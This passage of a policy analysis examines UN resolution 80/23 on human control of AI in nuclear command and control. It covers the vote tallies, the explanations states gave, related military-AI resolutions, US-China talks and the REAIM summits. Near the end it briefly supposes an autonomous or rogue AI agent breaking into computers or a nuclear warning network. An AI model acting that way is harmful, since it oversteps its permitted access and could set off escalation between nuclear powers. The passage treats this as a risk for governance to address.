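Sources differ on when the committee adopted the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 6 November 2025, but the Japanese broadcaster NHK had already reported the adoption on 1 November, in *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The UN record lists neighbouring nuclear drafts under the committee's 22nd meeting, on 31 October, which fits NHK's report. The later date may apply only to the committee's vote on a broader resolution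 about military AI.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine were the eight that had opposed it in committee plus the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it at both stages. China did not vote against it at either stage. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, were not surprised that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the text or abstained. Some of the opponents considered their national policies sufficient, and some disliked the idea of a UN text.

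India, Pakistan and China abstained in the committee, and the other six nuclear-armed states voted against the draft. This seriously weakens the case for calling the text a norm, because none of the governments whose conduct it is meant to govern endorsed it.

The 44 abstentions are more encouraging for the sponsors. All 29 NATO members with no nuclear weapons of their own abstained in the committee rather than vote no with the United States, Britain and France. So did Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection. Australia, another American ally, voted in favour, as did Ireland, Austria, Malta and Cyprus, the four European Union members outside NATO. The Union split three ways, with France opposed and the other 22 members abstaining.

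Delegations also voted separately on one paragraph of the draft. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for the paragraph but abstained on the text as a whole. North Korea abstained on the paragraph and then voted against the whole text. The three allies evidently had less difficulty with that paragraph than with the rest, and they may be easier to win over than one would think from the tally.

Other votes that day help to explain why the majority was not larger. The AI resolution received 118 votes in favour, about the same as a resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (119) and far fewer than one on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action (164). Many governments seem to have treated the AI resolution as a vote about nuclear weapons, on which governments have been divided along the same lines for years, even though its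 subject was new. However, only 9 states voted against the AI resolution, compared with 45 against the treaty resolution, because NATO members usually oppose the treaty resolution but mostly abstained on the AI one.

Analysts have mixed views of the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani think that, despite the votes against it, it has created an important platform for continuing talks about the human role in NC3. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes it as a cautious step towards reducing risk, held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Both assessments are plausible, because the Assembly put the subject on its agenda but could not make the nuclear powers take part in good faith.

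### The wider resolutions on military AI

The committee had considered a much broader text on artificial intelligence a year before the Mexican draft. The Netherlands and South Korea led that text, which covered AI in the military domain as a whole and was adopted as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that the committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed.

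The text made few demands of states beyond addressing the opportunities and dangers of military AI "at all levels" and voluntarily sharing knowledge with developing countries. Its sponsors listed the dangers as arms races, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of the technology to armed groups. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to catalogue all the norms proposed so far.

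In 2025 the Assembly followed up with resolution 80/58, which it adopted on the same day as the text on NC3. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report, the proposals for norms and next steps. By then the United States had moved into opposition.

| Resolution | Vote shown | For–against–abstaining | Of the five, against | Of the five, abstaining |
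|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024), AI in the military domain | Committee | 165–2–6 | Russia | None |
| 80/58 (2025), AI in the military domain | Full Assembly | 167–5–5 | Russia, United States | None |
| 80/23 (2025), AI in NC3 | Full Assembly | 118–9–44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | China |

France and the United Kingdom opposed only the text on NC3, so they cannot have been objecting to the UN discussing military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea led the broad resolution on military AI but abstained on the nuclear one in the committee. By contrast, Iran and Saudi Arabia voted for the nuclear text in the committee but later abstained on the broad one in the Assembly.

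The United States did not attend the Geneva exchange in June 2026. Its absence was a loss for the sponsors of both resolutions, because the United States has published more about its NC3 than any other nuclear power and American firms build many of the most capable AI systems. Other delegations could compare positions, but they could not ask American officials what "human in the loop" covers or press them to explain the US vote.

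The broad track's advantage for supporters of a nuclear norm is that it has far more support. The Secretary-General's report and the exchange also gave states something to do between votes, which resolution 80/23 did not. The drawback is that NC3 could easily become one item among dozens in a discussion of all military uses of AI, from logistics to target selection. A small foreign ministry that can send only one diplomat to Geneva might have to choose which track to follow.

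### The eighty-first session

The subject came back in autumn 2026, as paragraph 4 required. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India spoke on it at the committee's 13th meeting, on 19 October. Manish Tewari, a member of the Indian parliament, delivered the statement. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with* quotes him as saying that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that India supports the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

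This supports the sponsors' case. India cannot take part in a P5 declaration, and it had abstained on the Mexican draft a year earlier. In the First Committee it could endorse the principle on its own terms, before an audience that included Pakistan and China. Tewari also said India was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into multilateral legal arrangements, but he did not make the same offer about AI.

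The statement is narrower than resolution 80/23, though, because Tewari spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas paragraph 1 covers the whole of NC3. The News India Times headline includes "human-in-the-loop", but the phrase does not appear in the remarks the article quotes from him. India could automate its sensors, its communications and the analysis that reaches its prime minister without contradicting anything he said. India may also have held the same view in 2025, so the statement does not show that the resolution changed Indian policy.

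Other delegations discussed military AI more generally. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets and warned of the consequences without human control. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain. The EU's position is somewhat at odds with its members' votes, since most of them had abstained on human control over NC3 the year before.

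It is unclear whether the sponsors tabled a new draft on AI in NC3 at this session. Press coverage up to early November mentions neither a successor to resolution 80/23 nor a vote on one, so there is no reliable account of any change in wording or of how the five voted in committee or plenary, if they voted at all. The committee had begun voting on nuclear texts by 27 October, when Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported the adoption of a Japanese draft. The full Assembly was due to vote on that draft in early December, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). In 2025 the UN issued its country-by-country list on 18 November, and the 2026 list would settle the question.

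Mexico is still pursuing the issue. After a banking conference in Madrid on 3 November, its foreign secretary, Roberto Velasco, described a Mexican-led initiative to ensure that AI never decides to use weapons of mass destruction and that humans always take part in the decision, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). He did not mention a new vote, sensors or communications. His summary is close to India's position on the role of machines, but it also covers chemical and biological weapons, which the resolution does not.

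Skipping a year would not mean the sponsors had given up. An agenda item allows states to submit a draft but does not oblige them to, and the sponsors of some First Committee resolutions reintroduce them only every second year. A pause could give the sponsors time to negotiate with the countries that abstained. But it would weaken the case for repetition, since a government that opposed the text in 2025 would not have to defend its vote in 2026.

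### Does a repeated majority text become a norm?

The committee's long record of repeated nuclear resolutions is not very encouraging. Since 1982, India has submitted a resolution calling for negotiations on a convention to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, but those negotiations have not begun. Since 1998, India has also sponsored a resolution asking states to take their weapons off high alert, a step that bears directly on accidental war. The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes.

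In October 2026, Japan's resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons passed for the 33rd year in a row. It won 150 votes in committee, up from 145 the year before, but China and Russia opposed it and the United States and France abstained. In 2025, delegations asked for separate votes on 18 of its paragraphs. A resolution that returns every year tends to accumulate additions and old disputes. The AI draft still had few of these problems, with only one disputed paragraph put to a separate vote.

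States have sometimes gone beyond resolutions and made treaties without the nuclear powers. They adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and 74 countries had joined it by October 2025. It binds those countries, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Tewari repeated in October 2026 that it creates no obligations for India. A treaty on AI in NC3 with the same members would have the same weakness and even less effect, because its parties would be promising not to automate systems they do not have.

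International law gives this view only limited support. In its 1996 opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can help to show that a new rule of customary law is emerging. But it found that the many resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal had not established such a rule, because they had drawn large numbers of votes against and abstentions. Resolution 80/23 faces the same difficulty, with six nuclear-armed states opposed in committee and 44 abstentions. A norm does not have to be law, but a government accused of breaking this one could fairly reply that it had never accepted it.

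The sponsors have an advantage over the older campaigns for disarmament and no first use, which asked nuclear powers to give up weapons or options they value. Promising that a human will decide on any launch would require most nuclear powers to change very little, since several have already made that promise. Accepting paragraph 2 would therefore carry little political risk. If a government published a doctrine on human control without voting for the resolution, the sponsors would still get most of what they wanted, so published doctrines would be a better measure of their success than the number of votes. By that measure, they have had little success so far, apart from a few sentences from India.

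If the sponsors return with a new text, they will face the same choice between broad and narrow wording as the five would. A demand limited to the launch decision would match what China, the United States and India have already said, and might win support from Japan, Canada and some of the other allies that abstained. But it would drop the preamble's concern about warning and advisory software. The sponsors could try to keep both by putting the narrow demand and the broader request in separate paragraphs, so that a government could vote for the first without supporting the second.

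## The view that national policy is enough and a UN text is unwelcome

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States asked for votes on the Mexican draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, and then voted against it. They objected to the text, and none of them argued that a machine should be allowed to launch a nuclear weapon. The three Western states gave one short reason in a joint statement, while Russia gave several that the other three did not repeat.

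The committee's rules partly explain why these statements are so brief. Each delegation has five minutes to explain all its votes on the nuclear drafts, and there were more than twenty drafts in 2025. France's representative ran out of time, and her microphone went dead before she finished. France and Zimbabwe published their written texts. For most of the other speeches, the UN offers software-generated transcripts, often based on an interpreter's English, so their exact wording is less reliable.

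### France, the United Kingdom and the United States

France spoke for all three countries on 31 October 2025, shortly after the vote. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) devoted three sentences to the AI draft. The three governments said they had not been able to support it because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They then repeated their commitment to human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. This was more than a formality for the United States, because the Trump administration was endorsing broad wording that the Biden administration had adopted in 2022.

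The three states did not object to undefined terms, the choice of forum or the demand's coverage of all of NC3. They also did not mention the draft's opening lines on the elimination of nuclear weapons. In the same statement, they listed four drafts whose references to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons they rejected and several whose account of disarmament they considered unfair. The AI draft is on neither list. The disarmament language cannot have made the draft more acceptable to them, but nothing they said suggests that it decided their votes.

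The reason they did give is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Australia made the same complaint and voted yes. Its delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the text would have benefited from more balance and more on the opportunities AI may offer. Switzerland also voted yes, though it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan wanted a better balance and abstained.

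On the AI draft, the three chose the strongest form of opposition, although their complaint sounds mild. That same afternoon, they objected more gently to a draft on the nuclear-weapon-free zone in South-East Asia, which contained new language they disliked. Together with Russia, they asked for votes on that draft. Delegations voted on four of its paragraphs, and the committee then adopted the whole text without a vote.

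The complaint may be more serious than it sounds. The draft's preamble lists several dangers but only one benefit, help in verifying disarmament. US Strategic Command has told Congress that it wants AI to speed up human decisions. A legislator who opposed that programme could quote the resolution against it, and would have a better case if the United States had voted for the resolution. A government with such plans could sensibly vote no for this reason, although none of the three has given it.

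### American opposition to UN governance of military AI

The United States raised a broader objection to UN work on this subject over a different resolution, the Dutch and South Korean text on military AI in general. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association links this remark to President Trump's call for American dominance in AI and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would hold back their most advanced models. It sees the American vote on NC3 as consistent with that outlook.

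That may be right about the outlook, but American delegates did not make the argument about the nuclear text. They could hardly have made it in the joint statement, since France and the United Kingdom did not oppose the broader resolution. The United States could also have given a separate reason for opposing the AI draft when it spoke alone on its nuclear votes on 3 November, but it did not. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) shows the American delegate explaining several of those votes in detail, then referring listeners to the joint statement for the rest.

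Two general complaints in that speech do not fit the AI draft well. The delegate said that the obstacle to disarmament was not a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements, and asked sponsors to bring back their annual nuclear resolutions only every second or third year. The United States also opposed a new expert group on verifying disarmament because of its cost. The AI draft was new, and Mexico had told the committee that it had no budgetary implications and created no mechanism or process.

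The "global governance" remark may still matter for future votes. Washington's position on the broad resolutions has hardened since 2024. If it now rejects any UN discussion of military AI, no rewording of the nuclear text would win its vote, but if its objection to that text really is about balance, changing a few sentences might be enough.

### Russia's objections

Russia spoke on 30 October, the day before the vote, and urged other delegations to oppose the draft. It first argued that it was counterproductive to isolate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider context of strategic stability. Strategic stability is roughly the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first, and Russian officials usually take it to depend on missile defences and long-range conventional weapons as well as nuclear forces. On that view, a rule about NC3 alone would address only a small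 part of what strategic stability depends on.

Russia also objected to the forum. It said states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion because the subject is so sensitive. This would leave out Mexico and most of the draft's other supporters. But the P5 Process is not the only forum that would fit this criterion, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons.

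The third argument was that the draft was premature. The Russian delegate said that states had not agreed on a definition of artificial intelligence or on the related concept of human control. Without agreed language, any declaration or commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

This is Russia's best point, because the resolution does not define "control" or "oversight", and some states that did not vote with Russia partly agree. India also complained that some concepts lack a common interpretation. Switzerland, which voted yes, said the text did not take into account the specifics of ensuring human control in the nuclear field.

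But governments often accept a commitment before they have defined its terms. In January 2022 Russia joined the other four P5 states in affirming that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, although they had no agreed test of what counts as defensive. Paragraph 3 of the sponsors' text asks UN bodies and treaty meetings to develop common understandings of human control, and the sponsors hoped that a resolution would get states to start that work. Russia wants the definitions before any declaration, but if nobody is negotiating them, its condition amounts to an indefinite delay.

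Russia's position on terminology also makes a P5 declaration less likely. A bare sentence about human control would avoid Russia's usual complaint about transparency, but it would still use a term that Russia considers undefined.

Russia made a similar argument about the broader resolution a week later, this time drawing on law. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that "responsible use" of military AI was a Western idea. He said its criteria, such as that AI should be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, had no consensus behind them and were unknown to international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war. He also called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks, because AI in weapons could make errors and miscalculation less likely. Belarus complained that the same text lacked clear definitions, and Iran disliked the vagueness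 of "responsible application".

Iran nevertheless voted for the nuclear draft, which also contains vague terms. Its delegate praised the text for making the nuclear-weapon states more accountable, which suggests that a government's tolerance for vague wording depends on whom the wording is meant to bind.

Russia objects to a separate text on NC3 and to Western terms but, unlike the United States, has not rejected the UN as a place to discuss military AI. It told the committee that the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all members, could hold the discussion at no extra cost. In June 2026, a working paper by the Russian Federation (2026) set out its position on how states should address military AI internationally, "including within the United Nations framework".

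Russia did not state its own policy on human control in its speech on the nuclear draft, whereas the Western three could claim that they were already doing much of what the Assembly asked.

### The states that abstained

Several of the 44 abstaining governments accepted the draft's aim. The table compares what the main speakers said about the draft, including two that voted yes with reservations.

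| Country | Vote in committee | Complaint about the draft | What it said about human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Too little on AI's benefits | Commitment covers all critical actions |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear uses treated separately, wrong participants, too early, undefined terms | Concept not yet agreed |
| China | Abstained | Risks overstated, NC3 too sensitive, nuclear states' concerns neglected | Its weapons are reliable and controllable |
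| India | Abstained | Unclear concepts, stigma on a technology | Humans would decide on use |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow, ignores differing practices on secrecy | Only humans should decide on use |
| Japan | Abstained | Risks and opportunities out of balance | No position stated |
| Australia | For | Too little on opportunities | Humans must control the decision |
| Switzerland | For | Follow-up vague, AI risks mixed with general digital ones | Nuclear weapons need specific treatment |

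China was the most guarded of the abstaining nuclear-armed states. Its delegate, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), said that the draft's principles had commendable elements, but that certain paragraphs placed undue emphasis on the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as NC3. He added that these paragraphs did not do enough to address the legitimate concerns of all parties, particularly nuclear-weapon states. The objection about NC3 is difficult to meet by editing, since the whole draft is about NC3.

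Delegations voted separately on two paragraphs of the text, and China abstained on both. The preamble's sixth paragraph, on the technical failings of AI, passed by 94 votes to 8 with 47 abstentions. Paragraph 4, which only put the subject on the next session's agenda, passed by 101 to 7 with 43 abstentions. China's abstention on paragraph 4 suggests that it had doubts about discussing NC3 in the committee at all, as well as about the wording.

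India's explanation was closer to support. It acknowledged that AI in NC3 raises questions and said India's position was that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Manish Tewari's statement to the committee in October 2026 therefore repeated an existing policy, so the sponsors cannot claim it as a result of their resolution. India abstained because it considered the subject complex and some concepts unsettled. It also thought that AI might improve NC3 and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

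Pakistan voted for both of the paragraphs that were put to separate votes, then abstained on the draft as a whole. It agreed that AI in NC3 creates strategic risks and that only humans should decide on the employment of nuclear weapons. Its main complaint was that the draft covered too little. Its delegate said that fully autonomous systems and AI that advises commanders could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons, even if they have no connection to NC3. For example, if an autonomous drone attacked a Pakistani air base, Pakistan might have only minutes to work out whether a larger attack was under way. Pakistan also complained that the draft ignored differences in how much nuclear-armed states publish about their NC3.

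Japan was the friendliest of the three allies most often mentioned in this debate. It praised Mexico for listening to countries with different views and for revising the draft, called the topic important, and said it wanted to continue the dialogue. It abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities.

Germany and Canada did not explain their votes on the AI text, so any account of their reasons is a guess. The most useful clue is a statement that Australia delivered the same afternoon for 23 countries, including both of them, on a different draft about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. The 23 said they had abstained on that draft because some of its language was incompatible with their security arrangements, and that progress on disarmament depends on working with the nuclear-weapon states. The same reasoning could have led Germany and Canada to abstain on the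 AI text, which concerned American, British and French command systems and which all three of those countries opposed.

The voting pattern fits this guess. All of NATO's non-nuclear members abstained, which would be unlikely if each had weighed the definition of "oversight" separately. But Australia, which is also an American ally and signed the humanitarian statement before the committee, voted for the AI draft, so an alliance with the United States did not rule out a yes vote.

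### Which amendments might have won more votes

Mexico had already made concessions. It began consultations in July 2025, and Switzerland said the revisions had made the text more focused and better balanced. Egypt, which voted for the draft, regretted that it had lost a considerable part of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back" on it.

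The easiest further change would be to add a paragraph on how AI might make NC3 safer, for example by helping officers recognise a false warning. That would meet Japan's stated objection and one of India's. It might also bring in some NATO members that want to support the principle without appearing hostile to the technology. It would also remove the Western three's only stated objection, if that objection is sincere. The sponsors could test whether it is by adding the paragraph and seeing whether the three at least moved to abstention.

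India would probably also need the demand limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. That change would make an agreed definition of "oversight" less urgent and would suit China better, though China might still abstain if it does not want the committee to discuss the subject.

To win Pakistan's vote, the sponsors would have to mention AI outside NC3 and accept more openly that some states publish less than others. The second change is easy, because paragraph 2 already makes reporting voluntary and protects national security. The first would make the resolution broader, but India and China wanted it narrower. A sentence in the preamble about risks beyond NC3 might satisfy Pakistan without changing what the Assembly demands, but India could see it as aimed at its own conventional forces.

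The sixth preambular paragraph also needs redrafting. Switzerland abstained on it because the wording seemed to confuse general digital risks, such as intrusion by hackers, with weaknesses specific to AI, and could imply that an AI error might directly cause a nuclear incident. A second type of sensor and several officers would first have to miss an error in a warning system. A more precise paragraph would describe how AI could mislead those officers, which is the more likely danger.

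No amendment of this kind would satisfy Russia, which opposes treating the nuclear question separately and wants the states that possess nuclear weapons to lead the discussion. Each concession could also lose existing supporters. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it had voted to demand "total and uncompromised human control" until states eliminate nuclear weapons, not to license their use or the threat of their use. A text that praised AI in NC3 and demanded only a human decision could lose the votes of some countries that share Zimbabwe's view, though with 115 votes in committee, it could lose a few and still pass.

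### If policy already matches the text, what does a yes vote cost?

The resolution appears to place little direct burden on France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is not binding, the three have already published a commitment to human control, and the Assembly asks them to share only what their security allows. Mennesson and Harjani note that some opponents considered their national policies sufficient. This is a good reason to consider a resolution unnecessary, but a weaker reason to vote against one.

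The objectors' best answer is that a government knows what its own policy means by "critical actions" and can revise its orders as the technology changes, but cannot control how others read "control and oversight" in a UN demand. Suppose the United States let software reroute messages around a jammed link without asking an officer each time. Its own policy might allow this, since the software does not inform or execute a decision in any important way. A critic could still call it a breach of paragraph 1, and the US government might have to either reveal how the software works or leave the accusation unanswered.

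The supporters' speeches make this worry more credible. The "total and uncompromised" control Zimbabwe spoke of is stricter than anything the Western three have promised, and Iran welcomed the resolution as a way to hold nuclear-weapon states to account. Both countries could have quoted the resolution to any government that voted for it.

A state that wants to avoid new legal obligations also has some reason to keep voting no, given how the International Court of Justice treated divided votes in its 1996 opinion. In their joint statement, the Western three made a point of denying that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons contributes to customary law. They did not make this argument about AI, but they are clearly aware that repeated UN texts might be used against them.

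The sponsors can reply that explanations of vote exist to deal with this problem, because they let a government vote yes and state how it understands the words. Australia came close to doing so when it described the draft as a signal about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the demand in paragraph 1. The United States could have voted yes and added that it understood "control and oversight" to mean its existing commitment on critical actions. Critics might still have complained, but they would have had to argue with a published interpretation.

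The sponsors also reply that national policies may not last. A leader can change one without asking anyone, and possibly without telling anyone. American policy towards the UN's work on military AI changed within a year of an election. The US policy of human control over nuclear weapons has survived that change so far, but a Mexican or Kazakh official has no assurance that it will survive the next, or that other nuclear-armed governments will keep their own versions. A UN resolution would make a reversal more embarrassing, though it would not prevent one, and a government that sincerely intends to keep its policy should accept that.

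The fear of hostile interpretations justifies some caution about paragraph 1, but it is a weak reason to vote no. Abstaining with the same three-sentence explanation would have protected the Western governments' legal and political position almost as well, without putting them alongside Russia and North Korea in voting against a text on human control that is close to their own policy. China abstained, even though it was more worried than they were about discussing NC3 in public.

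## The view that agreement should start in other forums

A P5 text needs the consent of all five governments, including Russia, which is at war in Europe. The First Committee can adopt a text by majority, but no nuclear-armed state voted for the one it adopted in 2025. Some specialists conclude that agreement cannot start in either venue. They would agree on some wording in a smaller or less formal group, then bring it to the P5 and the UN once the states that matter most have accepted it.

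*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) sets out this sequence most clearly. In 2023, Alice Saltini had proposed a joint promise by the five. A year later, she and Yanliang Pan wanted the United States and China to reach a preliminary agreement first. Other states would then join through the P5 Process and NPT meetings, and a still wider group could join through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of voluntary conferences.

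Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, are less strict about the order. They suggest that nuclear-armed states work out, in pairs or larger groups, which features of AI they find destabilising. To align principles, they would use REAIM and the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a dialogue between nuclear-armed and other states. They also favour modest goals that governments can reach soon.

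Talks between the United States and China are attractive because only two governments have to agree, and because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems. But these talks leave out Russia, which has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States.

### The Lima affirmation

Such a pledge was proposed before the current interest in AI. According to the Arms Control Association, a US national commission on AI recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China about AI's effect on crises.

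Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That July, China suspended separate arms control talks in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. On 16 November 2024, the two leaders met in Lima on the margins of an Asia-Pacific economic summit and, according to the American summary, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider risk more carefully when developing military AI. Little is public about how officials negotiated the statement on nuclear weapons in the preceding months.

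The leaders did not define human control, schedule another meeting on it or provide a way to check compliance. That is probably why both accepted the sentence. It leaves each side free to use AI in warning and planning, and neither had to reveal anything about its systems.

Saltini and Pan wanted the two governments to build on it by first agreeing that AI must not raise the risk of nuclear war, and then setting a measurable limit, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Their model is American regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the regulator set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Engineers estimate such risks with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it and multiplies together the chances of each one failing.

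Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system falsely reports a missile attack once a year. A second type of sensor fails to correct the error one time in 1,000, the officers on duty then miss it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch because of it one time in 100. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10 million a year, which is equal to the limit. If the officers check the data with the same AI that produced it, they might miss the error one time in ten. The risk would then be ten times the limit, even though a human would still make the decision.

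This approach would let the two countries use different technology and still compare results. But the figures would be very hard to defend, because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and Saltini and Pan accept that the method is poor at accounting for human and organisational failings. Each government would also have to tell a rival what risk of accidental nuclear war it considered acceptable. Saltini and Pan think trying would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Neither government is known to have taken up the idea.

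### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima meeting. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice. Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing that spring to begin talks on AI safety, but progress was slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Trump's advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate with China, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement.

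Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, experts proposed red lines around nuclear systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Of the experts' three proposals, only the hotline appeared in the published results.

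ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one has "in November". Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or the armed forces.

The US and Chinese governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using their planned AI incident channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such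 events. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

On this account, the two governments would use the hotline to discuss nuclear command only if an AI system had disrupted it. A call could then matter a great deal, because Chinese officers who found a rogue AI agent inside a warning network might take it for the start of an American attack unless someone in Washington told them otherwise. But a hotline for accidents does not commit either government to keeping a human in the launch decision.

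In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The second item is the part of the published agenda closest to the Lima sentence, but it could apply to any use of AI, civilian or military.

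Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing.

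Bessent's formula is broader than the Lima one because it also covers conventional operations. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the formula would rule out a fully autonomous launch if both governments read it that way. It may also be weaker, since a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. An officer who switched on an automatic system hours before it fired might count as involved. The two governments have not published a joint text, so outsiders cannot tell what Xi accepted.

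It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The accounts from Shenzhen describe a conversation between leaders, not a session of the dialogue with technical staff and an agenda.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). This is some evidence that small groups can move faster than the P5. In March, Thomas Countryman had doubted that the five could repeat that sentence. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. France, which chairs the P5 Process, and the United Kingdom did not take part in the declaration. A three-way dialogue could give the P5 Process new material, but it could also leave the two European members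 with little to discuss.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, the first of them in The Hague in 2023. Each summit produces a text that governments may endorse or ignore, so no state can block it. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the "Blueprint for Action", which called human control "especially crucial" and adopted the broad "all actions critical" wording that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used in 2022.

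The Arms Control Association reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. China and Russia did not. Pakistan's endorsement is this forum's best result on nuclear weapons, because Pakistan has no place in the P5 Process and the Western wording is broader than anything India or China has accepted. Among the P5, though, only the three governments that had written that wording endorsed the Blueprint.

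The sentence had already been dropped from another voluntary text. The United States included it in the first draft of its Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which it invited other governments to join. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the final version of November 2023 does not mention nuclear weapons. He does not say why the drafters removed the sentence. They may have wanted more signatures, which is a constant temptation in any forum that measures success by the number of states that join.

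*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the third summit slipped from September 2025 to February 2026. When it met in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its closing text. France and the United Kingdom endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. Any provisions on nuclear weapons in the new text therefore had the support of two of the P5, one fewer than in Seoul. The earlier endorsements of the Blueprint, including those by Pakistan and the United States, formally still stand, but the United States can no longer be counted on to bring the summits' language into the P5 Process.

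### What has reached the P5 and the UN

The Lima sentence reached the First Committee, and a little over a year after the two leaders met, it was in the preamble to resolution 80/23. Supporters of this view predict roughly this sequence, in which two powerful states agree on a sentence and a larger body then adopts it as a reference point.

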